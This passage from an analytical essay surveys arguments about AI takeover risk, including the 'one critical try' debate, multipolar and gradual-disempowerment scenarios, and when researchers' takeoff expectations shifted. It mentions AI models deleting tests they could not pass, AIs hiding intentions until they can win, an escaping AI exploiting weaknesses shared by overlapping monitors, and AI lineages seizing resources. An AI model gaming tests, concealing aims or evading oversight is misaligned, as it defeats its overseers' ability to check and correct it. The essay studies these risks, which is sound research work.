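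Shlegeris accepted that nobody can remove all the risk, but said the story didn't show that the lessons would probably fail. He pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although the two places are different. He wanted to know which differences between a weak AI and a strong one would make safety methods fail.

He suggested comparing when AIs start wanting to take over with when they become able to. If they want to long before they can, researchers can catch weak AIs plotting and test remedies. If AIs are better than people at everything long before they want to take over, people can use them to help with alignment. The dangerous case is when AIs start wanting to take over at the same time as they become able to. One participant gave about a 60% chance that AIs would not scheme until somewhat after they had outperformed the best human experts at nearly everything.

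Takeoff speed affects how much time passes between AIs wanting to take over and being able to. Suppose the two are four steps of ability apart. If each step takes a year, researchers have four years to study the problem. If each takes a week, they have four weeks. The AIs Yudkowsky warns about are equally deadly in both cases, but researchers have more time to prepare in the slower one.

Yudkowsky answered with his own estimate. He supposed that two dozen things would change between the AIs that people can safely test and the AIs that could kill them. Researchers would notice early signs of twelve, correctly imagine another six, and miss the last six. Two thirds of their solutions would survive the surprises, but one third would fail, and he concluded that the result would be fatal.

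This conclusion assumes that every solution has to work. One commenter replied that good safeguards overlap, so a single working monitor can be enough to catch an AI. If three independent safeguards each have a one in three chance of failing, disaster is about 70% likely when all three have to work, but about 4% likely when any one of them is enough.

Real safeguards would fall between these extremes. An AI trying to escape would look for a weakness they all share, so their failures wouldn't be independent. But some safeguards would overlap, and Yudkowsky didn't show that losing any one of them would be fatal. He also doubted that society would use the extra time well, pointing out that AI models were already deleting tests they couldn't pass. Shlegeris replied that he was asking whether the argument about dragons was valid, not whether companies would behave sensibly. According to *What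 the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (2025), a forum post that collects reviewers' complaints about a hidden jump, Shlegeris felt that his opponents kept switching between what would actually happen and what would happen if progress were gradual.

### Many chances instead of one

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint in a review that the same post quotes. He thought the book went straight from present AI to vastly superhuman AI and skipped the most important period in between. In that period, people would first have to align an AI slightly below human level, and could then use it to help align the next one, and so on. MacAskill expected AI to go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, which is quick but leaves some time for these steps.

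A plan of this kind makes each step smaller but adds more steps. If ten steps each carry an independent 5% risk of permanent disaster, the total risk is about 40%, and at 1% each it is about 10%. Only steps at which AIs could win count towards this total, and a long takeoff may have many earlier steps that are safer. The plan therefore depends on people learning quickly enough to make the later steps very safe.

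Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to MacAskill that the book treats present alignment work as insufficient, not as irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how anyone can be so confident that it will be insufficient, especially if nearly human-level AIs help with the work and people find ways to gain more time. His question is fair, because "insufficient" can mean anything from a slight shortfall to a hopeless one.

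Bensinger also argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything necessary would go right, so a race to superintelligence carries at least a 10% risk of ruin. MacAskill, whose own estimate was between 1% and 10%, said he had disputed the book's claim that building superintelligence would predictably kill everyone, but had never disputed that the risk was worrying. Bensinger's figure is enough to justify drastic precautions, but it supports a much weaker claim than the book's title.

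Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought the book implicitly assumed a sharp threshold between superintelligence and everything before it. In the discussion of his post about the book, he returned to the example of Bob. He expected many generations of Bobs. The first would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams or run towns, and people would keep finding faults as the Bobs gained responsibility. He thought it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He also didn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a single night's run like Sable's.

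Barak allowed that people might explain the failures away, but said they would then have had "many shots and missed them all". A critic replied that this was already happening, since companies were patching individual failures without fixing their causes. Their exchange describes a plausible catastrophe under slow takeoff, caused by ignoring warnings. It would not require a sudden jump, and stronger institutions could prevent it.

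Others in the discussion replied that no number of earlier failures can test the case in which an AI knows it can win. They may be right, but people could still learn something about that case without testing it directly. If failures become rarer with each generation of AIs as methods improve, that is some evidence about the next generation, though it is weaker if training is also making the AIs better at hiding.

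### What near-certainty requires

Shlegeris was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he argued that the book's conclusion, that everyone will die whenever somebody builds it, also depends on nothing relevant changing before then. By that time, researchers may have years of experience with powerful AIs, and those AIs may have changed the world. Yudkowsky and Soares were confident that such differences wouldn't alter the outcome, but according to Shlegeris the book offers almost no defense of this view.

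He would have accepted a weaker conclusion, that human survival is quite uncertain and that developers aren't on course to justify confidence in the safety of powerful AI. In the comments on *The Problem*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. The critical-try argument supports this kind of conclusion well. In the invented example above, when lessons have an 80% chance of carrying over, failure is 26% likely even without a jump in ability.

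Near-certain doom requires much stronger assumptions. Even if c is zero, the example gives only a 90% chance of failure. The total could reach 95% if failure were 99% likely when lessons don't carry over, but c would then also have to be below 5%. A fast takeoff would make such a low figure easier to believe, because people would have little time to learn and many things would change at once. An AI's knowledge that it can now win might also keep c low in a slow takeoff, so Collier goes slightly too far in saying that the book's certainty requires a discontinuity. But someone who gives up the discontinuity has to defend a very low c in some other way, and the arguments about dragons and Bob don't establish a figure below 5%.

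Yudkowsky restated his case in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He complained that people kept hearing "one try" as a claim that AI would win instantly or that nobody could learn anything beforehand, and said he meant neither. His examples came largely from space flight. The Mars Observer probe's journey was gradual, but NASA still lost contact with it in 1993 after 330 days, probably because leaked fuel had slowly built up in its pipes. Engineers had learned from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but they had never reproduced eleven months in space on the ground.

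Another example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA built so that engineers could update its software from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Similarly, a misaligned AI might damage the tools people had planned to use to fix it.

These cases show that gradual change and earlier experience don't guarantee success, but they can't show how likely failure is, because Yudkowsky chose missions that failed. He agrees that most space probes succeed. He says this is because their engineers understand the physics very well, whereas nobody understands what happens inside present AIs nearly as well. That is a good reason to expect a worse record than NASA's, though it isn't enough to estimate how much worse.

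In the comments, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agreed that there would be critical tries. But he expected preparation with weaker AIs to substantially change the chance of catastrophe, and thought Yudkowsky's post gave no reason to revise that estimate. He thought the value of this preparation depended on how well people did it, how closely the weaker AIs resembled the dangerous ones, and how much time people had with the weaker AIs. That time depends directly on takeoff speed.

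## Loss of influence through competition, 2021–2025

The critical-try argument assumes that some AI eventually tries to take over, but humans could also lose control of the future without any such attempt. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano described people losing the ability to steer society because AIs pursue whatever is easy to measure. Later writers put more weight on competition. In their accounts, people and firms that hand work to AI outcompete those that don't, and humans end up with little part in running the world.

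### Firms that no longer need people

Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. The post contains several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or AI is responsible.

In the main story, "The Production Web", companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of what managers do, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated firms in construction, utilities and materials start trading with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, on generous terms, and the group can operate without any outside company.

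People like the results at first, because goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and courts are hard to persuade that such low prices harm consumers. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. The firms gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

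Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand regular reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the strict ones have to relax theirs. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down one automated firm would let another take over its market.

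He also wrote a fast version, in which software agents start making deals in a new digital currency. By day 30 there are five agents, and within six months they are paying for mines and well-defended factories. In the second year they cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so one would become about 60 million in ten days if nothing ran short.

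Critch asked readers not to concentrate on takeoff speed, because he believed that competitive processes could lead to disaster in both slow and fast takeoffs. He published this argument several months before Yudkowsky told Christiano that everyone would die in a slow takeoff too. It uses one mechanism for both speeds instead of arguing each case separately, as is usual. It covers only worlds with many powers and gives no probabilities. Critch did think speed could matter in a war, since a slow war leaves more time for somebody to make peace.

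Critch credits several predecessors, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans and come to disregard what humans value.

A commenter on the post asked where the harm comes from if each firm's AI does what its shareholders want. Such a firm would also be fully automated and efficient, and would trade with the others. In Critch's story the firms' real objectives are opaque products of training, so misalignment is already present. But aligned firms could still do some of the damage. Suppose a factory earns its 1,000 owners $1 million by causing $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The owners' combined share of the harm is only $125, so an AI that served them faithfully would run the factory anyway. Governments exist partly to prevent such harm, and the argument needs a reason why they would stop.

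### Why institutions serve people

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors offered a reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A shorter version appeared at a leading machine learning conference that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and enough consent to govern. Books and political movements need people's attention. If AI can supply the same things more cheaply, the pressure to serve people weakens. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken people's direct means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy.

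In the economy, the change starts with people losing their jobs and wages, which are most people's main source of spending power. Businesses also leave more of their decisions to AI. Each business has a reason to go along even if all of them would prefer to stop. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows how this can happen, using a game in which several identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves a firm *s* in wages, but fitting AI into the business gets harder, at a rate *k*, as the firm automates more. Workers who lose their jobs also spend less.

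Suppose each automated task removes *ℓ* from total spending, and *N* firms share the loss equally. A firm that considers only its own profit will automate a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, because its rivals bear most of the lost sales. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would automate only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. With ten firms, *s* = 4, *ℓ* = 3 and *k* = 10, they automate 37% of tasks when they compete and 10% under the agreement.

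This shows how competition can push firms further than is good even for their owners, but it doesn't address who controls the firms afterwards. It also depends on firms needing human customers. In Critch's story the automated firms buy from one another, so losing human customers would hurt them less and give them even less reason to stop.

In culture, AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that, until now, movements that made their followers unproductive, or killed them, tended to lose to movements that kept them alive and working. People might lose this protection when human work no longer matters, because a society could then adopt ideas that are very bad for them without becoming poorer or weaker than its rivals.

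### A state that lives on AI

A hypothetical country that taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20% illustrates the argument about the state. AI doubles the country's output, but most of the work and income shifts to AI firms.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital, including AI firms | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 24 | 8 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 36 |
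| Total tax revenue | 32 | 44 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 75% | 18% |

The government now has more money and could easily look after everyone, but it has less reason to. A month-long general strike would once have cost it about 6% of its annual revenue in lost wage taxes alone, but would now cost about 1.5%. If one AI firm that earns a third of all capital income moves abroad, the government loses 27% of its revenue. So when voters want to stop that firm from buying up farmland and the firm threatens to leave, the finance ministry has a strong reason to side with it.

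Governments' other reasons to serve people also weaken, even if no AI wants power or breaks a law. For example, a government that taxes wages at 40 percent collects $4 of every $10 that schooling adds to a citizen's wages, but it collects nothing if an AI gets the job. Officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out an order against the public, but machines that replace them might carry it out.

The first half of the example doesn't depend on falling wages. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the public finances of the European Union and each of its members, using 2023 data. Its baseline assumes that capital is available in any quantity at the going return. Under that assumption, automation raises output and wages but lowers labour's share of income. Workers could therefore become richer while the state depends on them less.

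Oil states give some idea of what might follow. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI taxes with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are funded largely by oil. The paper is wrong that most citizens of all three countries live in abject poverty, since the Saudi and Omani governments spend a lot on their citizens. But Saudis and Omanis have little say in how they are governed, and this matters most for the argument. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have kept both the oil money and the vote. Today's rich democracies would start from a position more like Norway's, although Norway has always needed its workers.

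The voters in the invented country can still elect somebody who will stand up to the firm. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents and liability, gives a similar answer to the worry about gradual disempowerment, noting that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This is a better answer than it may seem, because politicians want to win elections even when they don't need anyone's taxes. But it assumes voters can still work out what is happening and the officials they elect can still act on it.

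### How the losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote would stay independent of everything else. In the invented country, the AI firm can pay for lobbying, and AIs write most of the news. Politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to word them. Voters may come to think that restricting AI is backward or cruel, so the government relaxes its rules. The firm then earns more and can spend more on lobbying and news. One co-author said the most worrying possibility was the spread of the idea that people should give AI as much power as they can, as quickly as possible.

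How far these losses grow depends on how strongly economic and political influence affect each other. Suppose that losing one point of economic influence makes people lose half a point of political influence, and vice versa. An initial one-point economic loss then grows to about 1.33 points and stops. If each loss instead causes another 1.1 times as large, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison with a reactor uses the same arithmetic. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the effects "may be mutually reinforcing", and don't estimate the strength of either effect.

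The researcher Tom Davidson asked why the links wouldn't help keep conditions good, since conditions start out good. People with money can pay for media that serve them, and well-informed voters can protect their money. Feedback can stabilize a society or destabilize it, depending on how large AI's initial effect is.

### What the argument drops and keeps

Kulveit and colleagues claim that even incremental progress in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power, poses a substantial risk that humans will eventually lose their influence for good. They regard that loss as an existential catastrophe. "Incremental" describes the size of the steps, which could still follow one another quickly, so they are not forecasting slow progress. Their argument also doesn't require a slow takeoff to be more dangerous than a fast one.

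The argument assumes that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, and that institutions will treat people worse when they no longer need them. It also assumes that competition will be strong enough to stop people from holding back, and that their loss of influence will be irreversible. Unlike the older case for doom, it doesn't require one AI to jump ahead of the others or gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also doesn't require AIs to want power or to hide their aims until they can win.

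Kulveit also says the argument can hold even if AIs are aligned in the usual sense, meaning that they do what their developers want and approve of, and settle conflicts between those wishes without doing anything terrible. He accepts that it would fail if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Most of what developers call alignment falls far short of that.

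### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong website, made a bleaker prediction in 2025 in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. As a concession to his opponents, he assumes that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, and that experiments on nearly human-level AI teach researchers a reasonable amount about slightly superhuman AI. In his scenario, people keep some control over superhuman AIs and use them to build defences that detect and stop any AI trying to take off on its own. The Earth begins as a protected zone, with something like property rights.

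He also makes the pessimistic assumptions that governments can't agree on a global halt or a jointly controlled takeoff, and that nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

Trouble then comes from selection, much as in Bostrom's 2004 essay on competition among digital minds. AIs can copy and change themselves, and some lineages will try to seize as many resources as they can. Even a single such lineage, if it starts with a millionth of all resources and doubles its holdings relative to everyone else's each month, will own more than all the others combined after 20 months. The other AIs may be able to leave the Earth alone while the solar system still has unclaimed resources, but after that, sparing it would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

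Arnold compares this to playing *Factorio*, a computer game in which a stranded traveller builds factories on an inhabited planet. He tried hard not to harm the natives, but the only oil he could find lay under one of their colonies. He left the colony alone and eventually found another oil field, but this took a lot of time. He doubts that a long succession of AIs would all do the same, especially if those that did grew more slowly.

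AIs that saw this coming could agree to prevent it, and Arnold thinks they probably would try. But they would have to agree while the ones that cared about anything worthwhile were still strong enough. If AIs think a thousand times faster than people, a one-year delay gives them a thousand years' worth of thinking in which to change. The only lasting solution he sees is a safeguard so powerful that he calls it "pretty godlike".

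One commenter objected that if defenders can make a region impossible to conquer, the losers of the competition could survive and miss out only on the rest of the universe. Arnold thinks that even good defences would eventually fall to whoever had first taken whole stars and galaxies. That might be true in the very long run, but it fits poorly with a forecast of 10 to 80 years. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so most of the struggle in that period would be over the solar system. Another commenter doubted that anyone could plan so far ahead, comparing it to someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 trying to plan for nuclear weapons and Twitter.

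Arnold calls his conclusion a guess that deserves moderate confidence, says he has "tons of model uncertainty", and denies that everyone obviously dies. He thinks the 80-year figure and the assumptions he grants are very unrealistic, because he expects things to go worse. The essay supports a high chance of catastrophe only for slow takeoffs in which nobody fully solves alignment in time. Some of his bad outcomes, such as people being uploaded with only partial consent, are less severe than the title suggests.

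### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Davidson made the most detailed case against gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. The versions of the scenario he found convincing either relied on misaligned AI or ended with a few people holding most of the power. He thought that all humans losing power despite a technical solution to alignment was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

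He reasons that perhaps a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. They would want to keep their power, and they could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether they were about to lose it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed and then take charge of whatever the AIs had won.

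Kulveit replied that this gives leaders too much credit, because a prime minister or chief executive mostly serves the institution and gets some of its money and status in return. He expects AIs to be loyal to institutions in the same way. Someone who asked a government's AI about the problem might learn that only a massive reform of the state would solve it, and that the AI can't legally help with that. David Duvenaud, one of his co-authors, thinks governments are unlikely to let citizens have AIs capable of organizing an effective protest.

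Another critic argued that selfishness should keep some people in charge even without cooperation, since shareholders and board members won't vote to make themselves irrelevant. A defender of the paper responded by imagining two competing teams of people and AIs. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, but insists that its humans stay in charge. The more powerful team survives, and the defender expected that to be team A, with its humans no longer in control.

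The result depends on how much team B's condition weakens it. If team B loses 1% of its power each week, it has about 59% of team A's power after a year. If it loses 0.1% each week, it has about 95%, and real firms and countries often survive next to slightly stronger ones. The critic expected the loss to be small, because an AI can make all the everyday decisions while people keep the right to spend the profits. The defender expected that checking whether an AI is still trustworthy would take enormous resources, and that those who skipped the checks would win. Both agree that people will delegate nearly everything, so their dispute is about how much the checks would weaken a team, which nobody yet knows for AIs of that kind.

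Davidson also suggested leaving much of the work until later, because people would see a gradual problem develop and millions of AIs could by then be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. But people can respond late only if they still know how. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarizes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people hand work to AI because humans are inefficient, lose the ability to do it themselves, and then find it increasingly hard to resist.

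Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that in such scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it. He makes the same criticism of a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses.

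Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, sometimes before it happens, just as customers who fear a bank will fail can cause it to fail by rushing to withdraw their money. The result might be a major social conflict that stops or redirects the spread of AI. This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually lose influence without open conflict, but it doesn't show that they would win. Their chances would probably be best early, while a strike could still do serious damage.

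### Who would own the output

Davidson argues that if neither people nor AIs earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Human owners don't need investing skill to keep up, since an AI can invest for them.

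This is a serious problem for the economic part of the argument. Answering it requires explaining either how humans would lose their property or why owning it would stop mattering. Kulveit argued that ownership would stop mattering, because property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, and he had already argued that the state would need people less. Davidson replied that property depends on the state today as well. Another defender of the paper pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

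Kulveit also gave a historical example of income that goes to somebody in name only. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs from about the 13th century. The king once had much control over the money and now has none. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power by gradual drift. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and Parliament overthrew James II. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like an AI takeover, in which a few rulers are removed by force and the rest give up power to avoid the same fate.

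Owning capital protects only those who own enough of it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) estimates the share of total output that might go to the owner of the AI that everyone uses. The share is about an eighth if the owner's pricing power stays fixed. It rises to about a quarter if prices go up as the AI becomes more essential, to about a fifth if AI-run producers displace ordinary firms, and to nearly half if both happen. The higher figures are rough because the simulation doesn't model competition between those producers and ordinary firms. Still, they suggest why Davidson takes the concentration of wealth seriously while doubting that humanity as a whole would lose out.

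If a small group of people kept control forever, most humans would lose control of the future, though humanity, strictly speaking, would not. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is much easier to accept for someone who counts that as a catastrophe.

### Whether losing influence is a catastrophe

Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. He compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, refusing to hand over control might be the worse mistake.

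Britain's royal family shows that people can lose power and still live comfortably. Supporting all of humanity this way would cost more, but it might take only a small part of the output of a vastly richer economy. However, the royal family depends on other people who choose to pay for it and could stop. If humanity lost its influence, it would depend on AIs in the same way.

Zvi Mowshowitz considered this possibility in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He allowed that people might plan for a future they don't control and still get a good one, but he thought this would be extremely hard, and harder still if they lost control by accident. People who choose their successors can at least test them first and set the terms, but nobody makes that choice in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

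If catastrophe is defined to include a permanent loss of control, these arguments succeed, but only because the definition counts that loss as bad in itself. Someone who cares mainly about whether people live well would need a further argument that AI-run institutions would eventually neglect people. Critch's story about the oxygen and Arnold's about selection each provide one.

### Measuring it

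*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's AI, Claude, for early signs of this loss of influence. Two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. For example, somebody who loves a forest might ask an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it, then submit the comment even though it doesn't express what they think.

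The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of these cases daily. In some conversations, people asked dozens of times for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, including one who wrote "it wasn't me".

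Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risk, so a company that competes by training its AI to please users may make the problem worse. Among conversations with user feedback, these also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who leaves feedback might explain it.

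This is evidence that people sometimes like advice that weakens their judgment. It is only indirect evidence about institutions, since a person can follow bad advice about a relationship without any government or company becoming less responsive. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link: before people compete with independent AIs, they will compete with teams of people and AIs. If those teams win while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, more and more of the economy and culture will stop reflecting human values too.

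*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a formal index of one person's loss. The index is what the person could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve after dealing with the AI, both judged by the goals they started with. If those values are 10 and 7, the index is 3. A negative index means that the AI has helped. The model covers people who keep their goals but lose the ability to pursue them. It leaves out AI that changes people's goals, which is the larger worry in the argument about culture.

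Measuring the loss across a whole society is harder. The usual figures show how much people use AI, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that they don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer whose AI writes all the code may have more control than before. The note suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people involved.

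Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose tracking who belongs to the groups that can settle a decision. For example, if a lending committee of nine decides by majority and replaces one human member with an AI each year, the humans can still outvote the AIs after four years but not after five, even though the fifth change is no bigger than the others. Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to check whether they could return to human decision-making, which requires keeping people who still know how to do the work.

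## Which arguments came after expectations changed

Many people suspect that supporters of the case for AI catastrophe stopped expecting a sudden takeoff, kept the conclusion, and looked for another argument for it. To test this, we need to know when someone first made each argument and when people began to base the case for catastrophe on it. We also need to know when expectations changed, which people who were there remember differently.

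### When researchers stopped expecting a jump

Garfinkel gives the fullest recollection in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 question-and-answer thread. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and knew many effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. He remembered that a few years earlier, many of them had thought the risk was very high and expected powerful AI to arrive soon and suddenly. Some wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long. He was "pretty confident" that average views had shifted in the three years to 2020, with people believing less in sudden progress and worrying about a wider range of problems, though he said his memory might exaggerate.

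Another participant, who had started talking to researchers in mid-2016, thought the main views were already visible then. In summer 2017 this person heard many people, including staff at key organizations, say that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds did not appear until February 2018. Garfinkel thought the essay had changed many minds, but the change must have begun before it was published.

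They also disagreed about who had changed their mind. The participant thought that few individuals had, and that the average had shifted because younger newcomers agreed more with Christiano than with MIRI. If eight of ten researchers expect a jump, and twenty newcomers join of whom only four expect one, the share falls from 80% to 40% without anybody changing their mind. A newcomer who never believed in foom can't be trying to preserve the conclusion after losing that belief.

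Rohin Shah, one of the people the participant had in mind, said that his own experience matched Garfinkel's. Some people did change their expectations. One listener to Garfinkel's podcast interview put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than six months at about 50% just after reading *Superintelligence*, 10% to 30% by the time of the interview, and 5% to 20% afterwards.

Summer 2017 is a reasonable but rough dividing line. Beliefs may have started to change in 2016, and by Garfinkel's account they kept changing until 2020.

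### What 75 researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. They published the results in 2021. The survey asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

- one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in *Superintelligence*
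- many influence-seeking AIs turn on people, as in Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*
- AIs pursue what is easy to measure, as in Part I
- AI makes a war between humans worse
- somebody misuses AI deliberately

The median answers for the five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely. For the *Superintelligence* scenario, a quarter of them gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. By 2020, the sudden takeover was one worry among several, even for people who worked on the subject full time. Misalignment was still central, since the median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50%.

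The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their figure for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. This doesn't necessarily mean they had stopped expecting a fast takeoff, because the figures are shares of a fixed total. Suppose a researcher gives a sudden takeover a 4% chance and all other AI catastrophes together 2%. The takeover's share is two thirds. If the researcher then learns about other dangers worth another 6%, that share drops to one third, even though they still give a sudden takeover a 4% chance. Clarke and his colleagues gave the same warning about their result.

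A survey of people who work on AI risk also misses those who left the field. Someone who stopped expecting a sudden takeoff and concluded that AI was probably safe had little reason to stay. The survey therefore can't measure how many people gave up the conclusion along with the premise. They are the most important people to count, because the suspicion is that people kept the conclusion after giving up the premise.

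### The newer arguments in 2019

A year before the survey, Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) compared the case in *Superintelligence* with the cases people were making by then. He found that the book focused on alignment, assumed a sudden jump, and concluded from these that catastrophe was likely. In the book's argument, the jump would let one AI gain a decisive lead, stop developers from solving alignment by trial and error, and make a treacherous turn likely.

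Christiano and Katja Grace had stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still based their arguments on the alignment problem. Others relied on neither and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed. Many of the harms also fell short of an existential catastrophe, and he couldn't tell whether Christiano and Grace meant theirs to count as one.

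This description was fair in May 2019, when Christiano's two failure stories were two months old and filled a single blog post. It is less accurate now, after the long disputes over critical tries and gradual disempowerment. But it is awkward for anyone whose estimate of the risk stayed the same from 2014 to 2019, because they would have replaced a book-length argument with a few essays without becoming any less sure.

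Adamczewski also complained that it was often unclear which argument motivated people. Two commenters gave reasons for caution about his account. One thought that many people who worked on sudden takeoff had always considered it unlikely but prepared for it anyway. Someone who gives a sudden jump a 10% chance, and thinks half of such jumps would be fatal, already sees a 5% risk and doesn't need a new argument when others come to doubt jumps. The other pointed out that arms races, though a newer concern, partly depend on countries expecting sudden gains to favor whoever moves first, so a newer argument isn't necessarily about slow takeoff.

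### First mentioned and first relied on

The arguments for the slow branch are much older than the debate of 2017 to 2020 suggests. In the table, a "case split" is a claim that disaster follows, or could follow, from both fast and slow takeoff.

| Argument | First known statement | First detailed statement | First use in a case split | Before summer 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People come to depend on machines and lose control | 1995, Kaczynski | 2025, Kulveit and colleagues | 2016, Sotala, loosely | Yes, except the detail |
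| Competition squeezes humans out | By 2000, Moravec | 2004, Bostrom | 2021, Critch | Yes, except the case split |
| Automated systems pursue ends that nobody wants | 2014, Christiano | 2019, Christiano | 2019, Christiano, if alignment fails | First statement only |
| Many misaligned AIs turn on people | 2016, Sotala | 2019, Christiano | 2019, Christiano, if alignment fails | First statement only |
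| An AI needs only a few decisive skills | 2016, Sotala | 2016, Sotala | None found | Yes |
| A short lead is enough to dominate the world | 2014, Bostrom | 2019, Kokotajlo | None found | First statement only |
| Humanity gets one critical try | 2014, Bostrom, assuming a jump | 2022, Yudkowsky, without one | 2025, Yudkowsky | Only the version with a jump |

Sotala fits the first row only loosely because he listed both gradual and sudden routes to disaster without claiming that disaster was likely by each. The table has no row for Yudkowsky's 2021 remark that everyone would die in a slow takeoff too, because he gave little argument for it.

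All seven arguments were in print in some form before summer 2017, but only two of the seven detailed statements had appeared by then. The only case split from before that date is Sotala's, which is loose. Which arguments count as earlier also depends somewhat on when expectations began to change. If they began to change at the start of 2016, all four of the table's entries for Sotala come after the change instead of before it.

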